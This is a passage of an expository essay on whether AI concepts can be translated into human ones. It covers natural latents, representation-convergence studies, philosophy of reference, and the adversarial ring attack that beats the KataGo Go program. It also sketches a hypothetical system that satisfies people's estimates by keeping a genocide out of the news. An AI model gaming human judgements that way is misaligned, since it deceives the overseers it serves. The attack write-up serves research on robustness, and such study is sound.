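Withholding answers is a reasonable substitute when the question, like the one about the diamond, has an answer whether or not anyone can see it. Even so, the chosen examples may differ from real unjudged cases in ways the experimenters haven't thought of. The history of astronomy, which Friedl and colleagues use to explain latent variables, suggests a stricter test. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found the planet about one degree from that position. Researchers could similarly record a reporter's answers to questions that nobody can yet settle, then wait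 for a measurement that settles them. This would test the reporter on cases that were unjudged when it answered, though only ones that somebody can eventually check.

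## Whether more capable systems converge on human concepts

A direct translator can be short if the machine already has concepts close to the overseer's. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this is normally the case, because the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to almost anything that has to predict the world. Very different minds would therefore come to use roughly the same concepts, and most human concepts would have a faithful and fairly short translation into the terms of a highly capable AI system.

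Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to some evidence for such convergence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers find many features in neural networks that people recognise, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks into one that works. But none of this guarantees that a particular concept will carry over, and Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove the conditions under which it must.

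### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and give the same probabilities to everything they might see there. They may still explain what they see with different latent variables. For example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be the motions of the molecules in two well-separated portions of a container of gas that has settled to a steady temperature.

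A latent variable Λ mediates between the two parts if they are independent given its value:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Someone who knows the temperature of a gas learns almost nothing more about one portion of it by studying the molecules in another.

A latent is redundant if either part alone is enough to work out its value:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

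Here *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about the latent after someone has seen that part. Temperature is also very nearly redundant, because either portion gives almost the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Their main theorem is that any redundant latent is a function of any mediating one. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, and fix Bob's latent at some value *b*. We can calculate Alice's latent from *X*₁ or from *X*₂, and both calculations must give the same answer. But given *b*, the two parts are independent, so the probability that both calculations give the value *a* is the product of the separate probabilities:

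$$P(a\mid b)=P(a\mid b)\times P(a\mid b).$$

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent misses the mediation condition by ε<sub>med</sub> bits and Alice's misses the redundancy condition by ε<sub>red</sub> bits, then

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

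Wentworth and Lorell then ask what condition Alice's mediating latent must satisfy to be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use. Bob could use *X*₁, since *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁, or he could use *X*₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition, so only a natural latent guarantees what she wants. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in their labels.

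### Two long runs of coin flips

In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly, because the two runs are independent given the bias. The majority side is only approximately redundant, because two runs of a nearly fair coin can have different majorities. The table gives the chance, calculated here with a normal approximation, that heads also comes up at least half the time in the second run.

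| Heads in the first run | Chance of at least 500 heads in the second | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51% | 1.00 |
| 510 | 68% | 0.90 |
| 530 | 91% | 0.42 |
| 550 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 600 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Carol considers every number of heads equally likely at the start, and few of them are close to 500. The uncertainty averaged over all the possible numbers is 0.058 bits. The theorem gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation halves this, because the first run determines its own majority exactly.

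Bob can think about the coin differently from Carol. He might describe where its weight lies and how it tumbles, and never mention a bias. If his variables make the two runs independent, they also leave at most about 0.12 bits of doubt about which side came up more often.

The bound is useful only if the runs are long enough. If each "run" were a single flip, the second would match the first two times out of three, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The bound would then be 1.84 bits, which guarantees nothing because there is only one bit to know. Wentworth and Lorell make a related point about 1,000 rolls of a biased die. The bound grows with the number of observations, so it is much better when they treat the rolls as two halves of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations.

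### Concepts without a guarantee

The theorem assumes that the two agents agree on how to divide the observations into parts and on the probabilities of what they will see. They need to agree only about the parts in question. A system more capable than its overseer will presumably predict some things better than she does, and the guarantee does not cover those things, which are likely to include many of the unjudged cases.

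The redundancy condition is also hard to meet. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake and leaves no other trace, nothing else in the vault shows whether the stone is real, so the theorem does not guarantee that a system's variables include that information. An intention that someone never mentions or acts on also fails the condition.

The concept "fish" fits the theorem better. A biologist could tell whether an animal is a fish from a sample of either its head or its tail, so any model that fully explains the correlation between the two ends must capture whether it is a fish. But the model must also capture whether the animal has gills and whether it lives in water, and both of these rules fitted the overseer's eight judgements. The machine's variables determine how each rule applies to a whale, but the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the rules. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge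 that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists but does not limit its length, which was the difficulty in the Game of Life example. It does not imply that a network will have a separate internal state for a natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect one. A natural latent contains the least information that can connect the two parts, so a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will often benefit from representing it.

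### Electrons and human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that a capable system's concepts would be nothing like ours. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he called such a system "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and said that even GPT-3's contents, if people could read them, would probably not translate well into human thoughts.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this one belief. He thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it, and says that a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable if so. If human concepts had no faithful translation, a system could not reliably follow instructions given in human words. Even one that aimed to keep humans around would act on its own notion of "human", and might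 replace people with something that fitted that notion but used fewer resources.

Yudkowsky's reply was narrower than his 2022 claim. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because the concept of an electron is purely predictive. He expected less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example is "easy to understand". A person can sort problems by how much effort they take, but a machine may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort them by which of seven kinds of method solves them, and have no single category for easy ones. He considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

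It is not obvious which concepts are reflective. One participant in the discussion listed "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as unreflective ones. Another objected to the classification of "marriage", because whether two people count as married depends on how much weight someone gives to law, religion and custom. After a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may hold that the couple were never married, while their friends say they were.

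The main reply to Yudkowsky is that human values also affect what people do, so a system that has to predict people needs to represent those values. A commenter argued that treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them, and that the resulting model would contain their values fairly explicitly. He also expected, with less confidence, that it would contain the values people would reach after more thought. Someone who watches a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will come to care about, and knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

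The natural latents theorem supports this rejoinder only for wants that can be inferred from a person's conduct. Two long records of that conduct are like Carol's two runs of flips. If either record is enough to infer what the person wants, any model that fully explains why the records resemble each other must contain that information. Either record is probably enough to infer habits and everyday preferences. But what someone would want after years of further reflection may leave little trace in either, so the theorem offers no assurance about it. The commenter also conceded that a system could represent human values without adopting them, just as a detective can understand a murderer.

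Wentworth illustrated the opposite extreme with an AI that models the world as quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by calculating which sounds from its loudspeaker would have the effects it was aiming for, without using any human concepts. Asked to improve a company in a way that people would accept, it would act on some description of "company" and "accept" in terms of fields. One participant thought the AI could easily work out what people mean by such words. Another answered that this works as long as there are people whose reactions it can predict, but that when nobody is present to judge, the AI has to rely on whatever substitute for a human judge it learned in training.

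The quantum example is a worst case, and Wentworth did not expect a real system to work this way. A system whose concepts had no connection with ours would also struggle to learn from human books. Another commenter pointed out that it would have to rediscover science by experiment, which would take a long time. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so their concepts seem unlikely to be completely alien, but their reflective concepts may still differ from ours.

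### Networks compared with one another

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the best-known empirical version of the convergence idea. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises it as the claim that networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they get better at their tasks, even if their designs, data and training goals differ. The networks may be approaching a single accurate representation of the world, which the name compares to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

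Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using captioned photographs. They gave the photographs to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then measured whether photographs that were close together in the vision model had captions that were close together in the language model. Similarity rose with the capability of the language model.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures would rise with model size even if the models had nothing in common. Better models tend to have longer vectors, and long vectors look alike by chance when there are few items to compare. Suppose both models assign *n* items random vectors of *d* numbers that spread equally in every direction. The expected score on centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole table of similarities, is then roughly

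$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.16 for vectors of 192 numbers and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192. Real activations spread less evenly, which lowers the chance level but not to zero. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers raises the score expected by chance.

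Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassigned the captions to the photographs, repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best match, and did this many times. If τ is a score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed and *s* is the real score, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

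For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. The method was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models to calculate how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
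| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure takes the ten nearest neighbours of each item in both models and counts how many they share. Two unrelated models would share only about 1 per cent of these neighbours, whatever the length of their vectors. More capable language models share more neighbours with vision models, but the distances between items don't match more closely. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

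Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize that correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove the trend in overall structure. Whether networks converge globally therefore remains open. Other critics doubt that the original claim is definite enough to test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that "the same representation" means little until someone specifies which differences to ignore and which inputs to compare. Networks' agreement about photographs that people can caption may not extend to things that people cannot describe.

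Some similarity may also come from how engineers build networks rather than from what the networks learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Measured by centred kernel alignment, networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on the hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the models share a way of taking in text but not a way of reasoning about it. Because random networks also score highly, a high score need not come from learning about the world, but this does not explain why agreement on neighbours grows with capability.

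Even robust convergence would have two possible explanations. The networks might be learning how the world is organised, or how people organise it, since people chose the photographs and wrote the captions. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation, and suggest that the structure may depend on human brains or on conditions on Earth. An overseer could welcome either explanation, because the machine's concepts would be closer to hers in both cases. But if the networks have only learned human categories from human data, there is less reason to expect agreement to continue as systems learn from other sources.

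### Similarity to people as models improve

If capable networks and human brains are approaching the same representation, networks should become more like brains as they improve. Yu and colleagues found broadly this pattern in vision models. Models that classified photographs more accurately were more similar to one another and predicted human brain activity better. Accuracy, similarity and brain prediction were all higher in models with a lower local dimension, meaning that the vectors near a picture vary in fewer independent directions. Larger models and more training data reduced this dimension. The finding fits well with agreement on local neighbourhoods, but a correlation across models does not show that one property causes the others.

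The trend is less regular in language models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) tested three families of models on brain recordings from nine people. Models with about 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity better than those with 1 to 1.5 billion, and nearly as well as those with 14 billion. The study did not test larger models, so it does not rule out further gains at much greater scale.

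Models can also become less similar to people as they grow. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, so researchers compare reading times with a model's surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the model finds each word. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) explains that larger models used to fit reading times better, but beyond a certain size they began to fit worse. One possible reason is that a large model easily predicts a rare name that would slow most readers down. The same paper reports that the inner layers of larger models fit human data better than their final predictions suggest, so a model's predictions can become less human-like while its inner layers still match people more closely.

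The trend also varies across dimensions of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models agreed more with human word ratings on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). Yudkowsky's distinction would predict the emotion result, since emotional concepts depend on the person who has the emotions. Animacy fits his distinction poorly because it is a property of things in the world. The models' ratings on these two dimensions may still have been good, since larger models have less room to improve if small ones already agree with people.

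In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters received extra training on human similarity judgements. The larger models' judgements were closer to people's before this training, but afterwards all three models reached almost the same accuracy (56.8, 57.0 and 56.2 per cent). The paper attributes this ceiling to its method, which taught the models only the most important reason for each judgement.

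Most of these studies measure similarity without changing it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) changed it by training language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text. These models had less linguistic competence than well-matched controls, which suggests that some of what makes a model resemble a brain also helps it use language. The result does not show that a model needs the brain's concepts, because the training may have removed useful information that a very different system could store in another form.

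### Representations a model can put into words

Comparisons across many items reveal little about which of a model's internal states correspond to human words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand varied prompts to separate a general tendency to produce the word from the word's role in any one sentence.

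In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also split the model's full internal vector for a concept into a combination of a few word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance (the median across concepts and layers). Yet when the researchers swapped only that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder.

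Much of the remainder also affects what the model does. In another experiment, the model read a passage in the past tense and continued it in that tense, but the word "past" was not among its active word directions. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model used the tense in both cases, but represented it in a reportable form only when the task required it.

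These results are encouraging for familiar concepts, because they connect a human word to a state that controls what the model reports. The other 93 per cent or so of a concept's vector may hold grammatical details and other information that people would recognise if they had a label for it, so the results don't show that this remainder is alien. But the method can't discover a concept for which people have no word, because it starts from words in the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form only from single-token words.

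### The Go program that misread rings

A system can also exceed every human at a task and still lack a concept that beginners have. In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it.

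The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. Without search, KataGo plays at the level of a strong professional, and the attacker won all 1,048 games against this version. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker still won 95.7 per cent of games. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

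KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new attackers against each improved program. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defending program examines per move, and about 64 is enough for it to play above human level.

| Defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
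|---|---|---|---|
| No training on rings | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| No training on rings | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Changed ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
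| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped. The program trained on ring positions no longer lost to the original attacker, and the one trained through nine rounds beat nearly all its earlier opponents. But new attackers soon found other rings, in one case with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. People see little difference between the new rings and the old ones, and find them no harder to defend against. The training seems to have taught the programs many particular rings without the general idea of a ring.

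The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer. The new program also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design does not explain the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. An opponent with the same flaw would rarely exploit it.

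Go should be a favourable case for natural abstraction. The program and a human player see the same board under the same rules, and whether a ring is about to be captured is a fact that decides games. KataGo still did well in almost every game without judging rings correctly. Training may therefore not produce a concept that people find simple if the positions where it matters are rare.

The evidence is mostly behavioural. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, but a program could in principle represent them without using that information. Finding the flaw also took a program trained solely to win, after which people could recognise the mistake on the board. In a position that no person could assess, people might take a similar error for a brilliant move.

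## Why matching becomes ill-defined beyond human judgement

The rules of Go determine whether a group of stones is about to die, even if no player can tell. Similarly, a diamond is either still in its vault or not, even if a thief would have left no trace. Many human concepts may not have a definite answer like this in cases people can't judge. Some philosophers and engineers argue that, far enough from the cases people can judge, no translation of these concepts into a machine's terms is correct, so even a better translator could not find a correct one.

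### The argument in five steps

1. People can check whether a machine's concept matches theirs only against human judgements.
2. These judgements cover only some cases.
3. A more capable system distinguishes cases that the judgements do not cover.
4. Several extensions of the human concept agree on every judged case.
5. Nothing in the way people use the concept selects one of these extensions.

If all five claims hold, the argument concludes, no fact determines which extension a translator should follow.

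Step 1 is roughly right. A later measurement can also serve as a check. For example, someone could take the stone out of the vault and test its hardness, but that test counts only because people accept hardness as a mark of diamonds. Step 1's weakness is that it concerns how people find out about a match, not what makes something a match. Either it rained on a certain uninhabited island on a certain day in 1500 or it did not, even though nobody can check.

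Nobody disputes step 2, but its force depends on whether "judgements" means only the answers people have given, which cover very few cases, or also the answers they would give if someone explained a case to them, which cover many more. For example, the overseer who has always identified fish by their gills would say that a whale is not a fish if someone explained that whales have no gills.

The new cases in step 3 can arise in two ways. First, the system may encounter something unfamiliar. For example, a white cat is new to a network that learned to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, even though what the network can detect has not changed. Second, the system may start to detect a difference that people have ignored, and so separate cases that they had treated as the same.

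Let *F* be the set of extensions that agree with every judged case, and let *F*\* be those that remain after all the relevant facts, known or unknown, have ruled out whatever they can. Steps 1 to 4 establish that *F* has more than one member, so the judged cases underdetermine the extension. The extension is indeterminate only if *F*\* also has more than one member. Steps 1 to 4 don't establish this, because they also hold for the diamond, which has a definite location.

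Only step 5, the claim that facts about human use are compatible with several extensions, bears on *F*\*. The argument also needs the unstated premise that no other facts, such as facts about the things people were talking about, narrow these extensions to one. Even if the argument succeeds, it affects only the cases on which the members of *F*\* disagree. For example, a lorry is still not a fish, even if it is doubtful whether a whale is one.

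### Open texture

In a 1945 essay, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave the classic reason for believing step 5. Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Or suppose a metal passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought people have no rule ready for such cases, and could not have a rule for all of them, because nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up. He called this feature of our concepts open texture.

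Open texture differs from vagueness. People are unsure how many grains make a heap, but they could remove that doubt by agreeing on a number. They have no such doubt about what counts as gold. If they ever needed a rule about radiation, they could add one, but another unforeseen case would still be possible.

A more ordinary case came up at a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers had little difficulty placing the visitor, but they could have done it in several sensible ways, and they chose according to their goals.

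This shows how hard it is to establish step 5. If the organisers' purposes already favoured one way of treating the visitor, then a fact about them settled the case before anyone thought about it. If their legal and practical purposes conflicted and neither took priority, the decision created a new rule. Waismann's examples show that explicit rules don't cover every case. Purposes and habits may cover more cases, but they seem unlikely to cover them all.

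Gigantic cats are not a practical problem. Open texture matters more for a system that searches through millions of unfamiliar plans, because some of those plans will produce things that people have never had to classify.

### What "mass" referred to before relativity

Physics supplies a case in which the surprise actually came. Hartry Field analysed it in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists used "mass" as the name of one quantity, but relativity has two. A body's rest mass, *m*₀, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass depends on its speed *v* relative to the observer:

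$$m_{\text{rel}}=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where *c* is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two quantities differ by roughly five micrograms per kilogram. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is twice the rest mass. Newton could not have made a measurement that separated them.

| What a Newtonian physicist would say | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
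|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | true | false |
| This brick has more mass than the feather beside it | true | true |

Each reading keeps one central Newtonian belief and gives up another. Field argued that no fact about the earlier physicists makes either reading the correct one, and concluded that their word partially referred to both quantities. On his account, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. It is therefore still true that the brick has more mass than the feather, but the sentence about momentum is neither true nor false. In the notation above, *F*\* has two members, which agree about almost everything a Newtonian physicist ever measured.

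Thomas Kuhn had gone further, holding that the physical referents of Einstein's concepts are "by no means identical" with those of the Newtonian concepts that share their names (quoted in Norton 2017, *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*). If so, the old word referred to neither of the two quantities. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that such words can change their reference, but finds that theory change has not been conclusively shown to cause this.

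Other philosophers try to secure reference within the range where an old theory worked. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, discusses a theorem about two theories that succeed in the same domain. Under natural conditions, the older theory contains terms that were responsible for its success and that correspond, within that domain, to terms of the newer theory. Mass is one of his examples. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes accepting a term if its supposed referent can be specified within the range where its theory is accurate.

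These proposals are encouraging for an overseer who deals only with slow-moving bodies, because her word "mass" corresponds to something in the machine's model at low speeds. But rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at those speeds, so a correspondence that holds only there doesn't settle which one she should use at higher speeds. Most physicists today reserve "mass" for rest mass, but they adopted that convention after they understood both quantities, so it is weak evidence about what Newton meant.

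### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong calls the general phenomenon model splintering. It occurs when someone moves to a better model of the world and a concept that was clear in the old model no longer refers to one thing in the new one. Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. These loyalties were compatible while Yugoslavia existed. After it began to break up in 1991, they conflicted, and his earlier conduct might not have shown which of them he would keep.

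Armstrong also works with an artificial example. A factory produces "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that do not glow, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that do. A machine earns a point for each rube. Let *r*, *s*, *c* and *d* equal 1 if an object is red, smooth, a cube and dark (meaning that it does not glow), and 0 otherwise. Every scoring rule of the form

$$R=\alpha r+\beta s+\gamma c+\delta d,\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta=1,$$

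gives each rube 1 point and each blegg none. The rules disagree as soon as the features separate.

| Object | Count red things | Count cubes | Equal weights | *c* + ½*s* + ½*d* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry red cube, dark | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Furry red egg, glowing | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The rule in the last column penalises redness, although every rube in the factory was red. A preference for simple rules would exclude it, but would not settle whether to count red things or cubes, since those two rules look equally simple.

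A more detailed model does not necessarily split a concept. If the machine learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, but both shades occur only on smooth dark cubes, all the sensible rules still classify the objects the same way. Whether the concept splits depends on whether its features can occur separately.

The order in which a machine learns can also affect its goal. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue one an egg, and that the machine can detect only colour. It learns to count red things. It then moves to a place where colour and shape vary independently, and later acquires a sensor for shape. By then its goal is plainly to count red things, and the new sensor gives it no reason to change. If a second machine acquires the shape sensor just as it leaves the training environment, it has no more reason to count red things than to count cubes. The order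 of events determines what the first machine counts, but it gives no reason to think that the people meant red, since both machines learned from the same human judgements.

Armstrong distinguishes two situations that look alike to a machine. People may have a real preference that they haven't expressed in enough detail, so asking them more questions will help. Or their preference may not extend to the new case, so questions are not enough. The first is underdetermination again and the second indeterminacy, now applied to values. They are hard to tell apart in practice because people who have no view on a case will often form one when asked.

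### Values defined in a mistaken model

In these examples a concept has too many counterparts in the better model. It may also have none. Wentworth starts from this possibility in *The Pointers Problem*, where he represents a person as an agent with a model of the world *H* who chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{H}[\,u(X)\mid a\,].$$

The function *u* measures how good things are, and *X* stands for latent variables in the person's model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about these variables themselves, not their own estimates of them. If a woman hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy, she wants the friend to actually be happy, even if she will never find out.

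An AI system that aims only to satisfy people's estimates will go wrong. Suppose it shows people pictures of possible futures and asks which they prefer. In some of these futures, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it. People rank those futures highly unless the news covers the mass graves, so the system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

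The obvious correction is to aim at *u*(*X*) itself, but this requires the system to find something in its own model that corresponds to *X*, a variable in the person's model. If she values the happiness of ghosts, and no ghosts exist, a system with a better model has nothing to put in place of *X*. If it adopts her model instead, its predictions will be wrong. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the difficulty of finding what, if anything, a model's latent variables correspond to.

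He does not think every concept is like "ghost". Trees form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could notice it. So some latent variables point to something outside the model, and the task is to identify which ones do and what they point to.

People's choices are a poor guide to their values because they reveal nothing about how much someone values the happiness of people her choices will never affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the need to predict the rest of a person's values from a limited sample. But better prediction would not by itself solve the problem of ghosts, in which the person's own model of the world is wrong.

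Suppose a community bases almost all its values on keeping its dead ancestors happy, then learns that the dead have no feelings. Its members might drop these values, keep them all without the justification, or reinterpret "keeping the ancestors happy" as something more abstract, such as honouring their memory. They might also revise only the values that ancestor worship had distorted. Different people would probably respond differently, and the community's earlier practice may not determine which response is faithful to its original values.

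This strongly supports step 5, though it concerns goals more than questions. A translator can answer the question "Are the ancestors happy?" by reporting that the dead have no feelings, which is true and informative, but there is no similarly straightforward way to translate an instruction to keep the ancestors happy.

### Water, harm and persons

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam give a reason to doubt the unstated premise that only human use determines a word's extension. Putnam imagined a planet like Earth where the rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that an Englishman of that time who called a glass of XYZ "water" would still have been wrong, because he meant the stuff in his own rivers, whatever its nature, and that stuff was H₂O.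 On this view, whether the word applied depended on the liquid's composition rather than on people's judgements.

If many concepts work like this, a more capable system could find out what the samples have in common, as chemists did, instead of guessing how people would extend the concepts. It could even correct its overseers. The account fits "gold" and "diamond" well. A glass copy falls outside the concept of an overseer who has seen only real diamonds, even if she knows no chemistry.

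However, this works only if people intend their word to apply to whatever shares the samples' hidden nature and not, for example, to whatever can be used as a drink. The samples must also have one hidden nature that matters. Putnam discussed jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, and people call both jade. A glass of water is also a sample of liquid, of drinkable stuff and of hydrogen compounds, so pointing at it does not by itself determine which kind the word names.

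Critics doubt that the causal theory is complete even for scientific terms. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, argues this for "homology", a natural kind term from biology, and adds that including descriptions of the referent does not fully fix the theory. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the complaint that the theory makes reference too easy and cannot explain how a term could fail to refer. For example, if "ghost" meant whatever causes reports of ghosts, then ghosts would exist even if draughts caused the reports.

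Norton suggests judging how far the theory reaches by how closely the candidate referents are packed together. Suppose someone weighs a bag of coins of about 5 grams each and gets 51 grams. She concludes that it holds ten coins, because 10.2 coins is not a candidate. Similarly, when candidates are sparse, a word can keep its referent despite many errors in what people believe about it. Jews, Christians and Muslims hold conflicting beliefs about Jerusalem, but they all refer to the same city, since no other city nearby fits most of what any of these groups believes.

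Any mathematical function has others very close to it. The functions *y* = *x* and *y* = sin *x* both pass through zero with the same slope. At *x* = 0.1 they give 0.1 and about 0.0998, but at *x* = 3 they give 3 and about 0.14. Someone who could check a function only roughly, and only near zero, could not tell which of the two she had been using.

Norton argues that Kuhn's example of "mass" fails if the candidates are sparse. Field's analysis suggests that sparse candidates do not always settle what a word refers to, because its reference can be indeterminate between just two of them.

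"Harm" seems to belong with the functions. Someone may count as harmed if she is worse off than before, worse off than she would otherwise have been, or worse off than she was entitled to be. A theory of harm must also say whether a loss she never notices counts, and how large a risk must be to count. Many of these choices allow small variations, and the resulting concepts agree on cases such as broken legs and stolen wages. A chemist can't find a hidden nature of harm by examining a broken leg. A moral realist may expect something to play the role of that hidden nature, but Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment about "good" on two planets suggests that people would not let a word of this kind refer to whatever happens to regulate its use.

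"Person" is harder to classify. Nearly everyone we have called a person has been a living human being, with one body and one continuous stream of memories. An exact working copy of a human mind in a computer would have the memories without the organism, so "person" could refer to either the organism or the stream of memories. These candidates are few and fairly distinct, unlike those for "harm". But the facts don't rule one out in the way that water being H₂O rules out XYZ, because both were present in every sample.

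The appeal to the world therefore answers step 5 for only some concepts. It helps most with substances and physical objects, and least with the evaluative concepts that overseers most need a system to share.

### Concepts too strange to translate

The argument so far assumes that people's concepts and the machine's can be compared. Kuhn thought that some of the people who called Copernicus mad used "earth" to mean something fixed in place, so a moving earth made no sense to them. If human concepts can differ this much, a machine's concepts might have no translation into ours.

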